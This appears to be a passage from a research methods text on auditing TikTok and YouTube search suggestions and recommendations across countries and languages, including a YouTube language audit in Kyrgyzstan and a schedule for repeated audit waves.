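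There is some evidence that TikTok's suggestions vary with local circumstances. AI Forensics' *Analyzing TikTok's "Others Searched For" Feature* examined suggested searches about German political parties. Suggestions for all but two of the parties included references to the far-right AfD. About 8% of suggestions contained possible dog whistles, coded phrases that can carry a political message, such as "califat in Germany". This feature is separate from autocomplete, and a single global model could produce such local suggestions if it used local searches as input.

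Thomas (2024), in *TikTok ‘promoted misogyny and negative stereotypes’ in run-up to EU elections*, reported on a study that found toxic TikTok search suggestions about women and minorities in Finland. Auditors would need to run the same test elsewhere to learn whether the problem is specific to Finnish moderation or common to every language.

Auditors will soon be unable to repeat the thesis's scoring exactly, because Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe how heavily researchers had come to depend on this one company's tool. Auditors who switch to another classifier should also use it to rescore their old suggestions. Otherwise, a rise in the share of suggestions flagged as toxic from 6% in 2025 to 9% in 2027 might only mean that the new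 classifier is stricter. If the new classifier flags 10% of the 2025 suggestions, toxicity has not risen and may have fallen slightly.

### Words and groups that do not translate

A query list translated word for word may test something else in another country, because racial categories and the groups that face prejudice differ. In Russian, for instance, some people use the word for "black" as an insult for people from the Caucasus and Central Asia. *Empire Amplifier* used ethnic categories chosen by a Kyrgyz author: Kyrgyz, other Central Asian, Caucasian (from the Caucasus), Slavic and other. An American list of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic would have grouped Kyrgyz people with Chinese and Indian people, and would have had no separate category for people from the Caucasus.

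Even a correct translation may sound unnatural. In their comparison of Google and Baidu, Liu and colleagues translated "why are [group] so" with Baidu's translation software and used both a formal and a conversational Chinese version. Testing both is sensible, because a large difference in the results would show that the wording matters. But translation software cannot determine which version people would type, or whether a group's name is neutral, old-fashioned or insulting.

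Some recent audits start from local words instead. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used three native-language keywords for each of seven kinds of harm in France, Italy and Sweden. The countries had about 620, 396 and 98 moderators for their languages, but Sweden has about a sixth of France's population, so the two have roughly the same number of moderators per person. Comparing them may therefore not show whether fewer moderators mean more harmful videos. Each country's passive collection took five days, but the whole collection ran from 30 December to 11 January, so the three periods did not fully coincide. A country whose five days included New Year's Eve may have received different videos for that reason alone.

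To write equivalent queries about race, an auditor can ask people from the affected groups in each country which words others use for them and which prejudices they encounter. Local speakers then write queries that serve the same purpose in each language, even if the literal meanings differ. These can include a neutral question, a common stereotype and a question using a slur. A second speaker translates the queries back without seeing the originals and notes any change in tone. A trial run shows which terms people search for often enough to produce suggestions.

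Words that exist in two languages need a separate label. In Spanish, "negro" is the ordinary word for the colour black, while in English it is a dated and often offensive term for a Black person. A search box has to infer which language the user means, and the result may differ between Madrid and Miami.

When comparing countries, it is safer to use the gap between racial groups within each country than the raw rates. Suppose 12% of queries about Black people and 4% of those about white people bring up insults in one country, compared with 30% and 22% in another. The second country has far more insults but the same gap of 8 points. Its higher rates may come from weaker filters or harsher queries. The gaps aren't perfectly comparable either, since the groups have different histories in each country, but using them avoids mistaking a harsher set of queries for more racial bias.

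### The audit in Kyrgyzstan

*Empire Amplifier* began when researchers who spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in the capital, Bishkek, heard parents blame YouTube for their children's preference for Russian. An American and Kyrgyz team then developed the study's questions with local research assistants and the families.

The researchers took popular YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan from Google Trends and sorted them into 59 that interested children and 85 that interested adults. They had already seen 35 of the children's searches, or similar ones, among the families. One author fluent in Kyrgyz, Russian and English wrote the translations and another checked them. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. Two students judged each video and a third settled disagreements.

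Searches in Russian or Kyrgyz mostly returned videos in the same language as the search. But for the 52 terms spelled the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic for "Harry Potter", the odds that a result was in Russian were almost five times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz. Children's searches returned more Russian videos than adults' searches, even when the team used equal numbers of searches in each language.

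Some sock puppets then watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos and followed YouTube's recommendations for eight steps. By the last step, they were getting more English videos, and more wordless videos, than Kyrgyz ones. Puppets that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults still got mostly Kyrgyz videos.

The language of the videos was closely linked to the ethnicity of the people in them. Of the 1,378 videos in which the students saw ethnically Kyrgyz people, 90.3% were in Kyrgyz. Only 2.7% of the 4,424 Russian-language videos showed ethnically Kyrgyz people, so a child who gets Russian recommendations sees few Kyrgyz faces. However, the team did not vary the apparent ethnicity of its puppets, so the results don't show whether YouTube treats Kyrgyz and Slavic users differently.

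The researchers argue that a shortage of Kyrgyz videos does not explain the results, since just two channels offered over 1,300 hours of videos for children. That shows YouTube had enough Kyrgyz videos to recommend, but not that they were as popular or numerous as Russian ones. A recommender that favoured videos watched across the former Soviet Union could produce the same pattern without treating the Kyrgyz language differently.

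The team ran its browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan and compared Bishkek with Kochkor, a village in a region where over 99% of people are ethnically Kyrgyz and hardly anyone is a native Russian speaker. In each place, 232 new puppets recorded the first six videos on YouTube's homepage. The shares of Russian and Kyrgyz videos did not differ detectably between the two places. With 1,392 recommendations from each, the team would probably have detected a large difference.

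A virtual private network (VPN) or proxy server would have been cheaper, but few of them offer an address in a Kyrgyz village.

| | Machines in the country | VPN or proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Known to the auditor, down to the village | Stated by the provider, sometimes wrongly |
| Connection | The same networks as local users | Often shared with strangers, which can lead to blocks |
| Cost | Equipment and a local partner | A subscription |
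| Number of places | Few | Many countries and large cities |

A platform may get the location of a local machine wrong. An internet provider may register its village addresses in the capital, in which case YouTube would have placed both sets of users in Bishkek. Local addresses therefore need the same geolocation check as proxies. Auditors can also run 20 puppets through a VPN and 20 on local machines at the same time. If the two groups differ no more than twin accounts do, the VPN is probably good enough for the rest of the audit.

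The team also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. In Algeria, it expected YouTube to favour French, the former colonial language, but the most frequent recommendations were recitations of the Quran. The code still worked, but the audit's question did not suit Algeria, and the researchers could not interpret the result without knowing how Algerians use YouTube or what worries them about it.

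### A schedule of repeated waves

A long-running autocomplete audit needs a fixed core of queries so that auditors can compare one year with the next. For example, the core could have 50 templates, each filled in with one term for each of four groups, for a total of 200 queries. The auditor would also write two secret batches of 200 queries each and 80 harmless queries, 20 per group.

| When | What to run | What the auditor learns |
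|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Core, first secret batch and harmless queries in every country at once | The starting point |
| Week 1 | The same queries with unchanged code | How much results vary without an obvious cause |
| Every three months | Core and harmless queries | The trend |
| 1, 4 and 12 weeks after publication | Core, first secret batch and harmless queries | Whether the company repaired or patched the system, and whether the fix lasts |
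| Once a year | Core, plus new terms from local speakers | Whether the language has changed |

Auditors don't type the second secret batch of queries until shortly before the next publication. They add new terms to the list but keep the old ones, even those that have gone out of fashion. The largest wave has 480 queries and would take just under nine hours per country with ten browsers, each waiting 11 minutes between queries.

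Feeds need longer waves because the political accounts on TikTok had low points on individual days, and two weeks per wave would cover several of these. Each wave should use new accounts with the original settings, plus a few kept from earlier waves to show how an account's age affects its feed. If a redesign breaks the script, the auditor should try to run the old and new versions side by side before the old one stops working completely.

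Coders' standards can also shift over the years, which can look like a change in the platform. Auditors can prevent this confusion by mixing old and new suggestions, removing the dates, and having the same people label them all.

Later changes in the racial gap can then be compared with its change between weeks 0 and 1. If insults fall from 12% to 7% of queries about group A over a year, and from 5% to 4% for group B, the gap has shrunk from 7 points to 3. That is a convincing improvement if the gap moved by half a point in the first week, but not if it moved by three.
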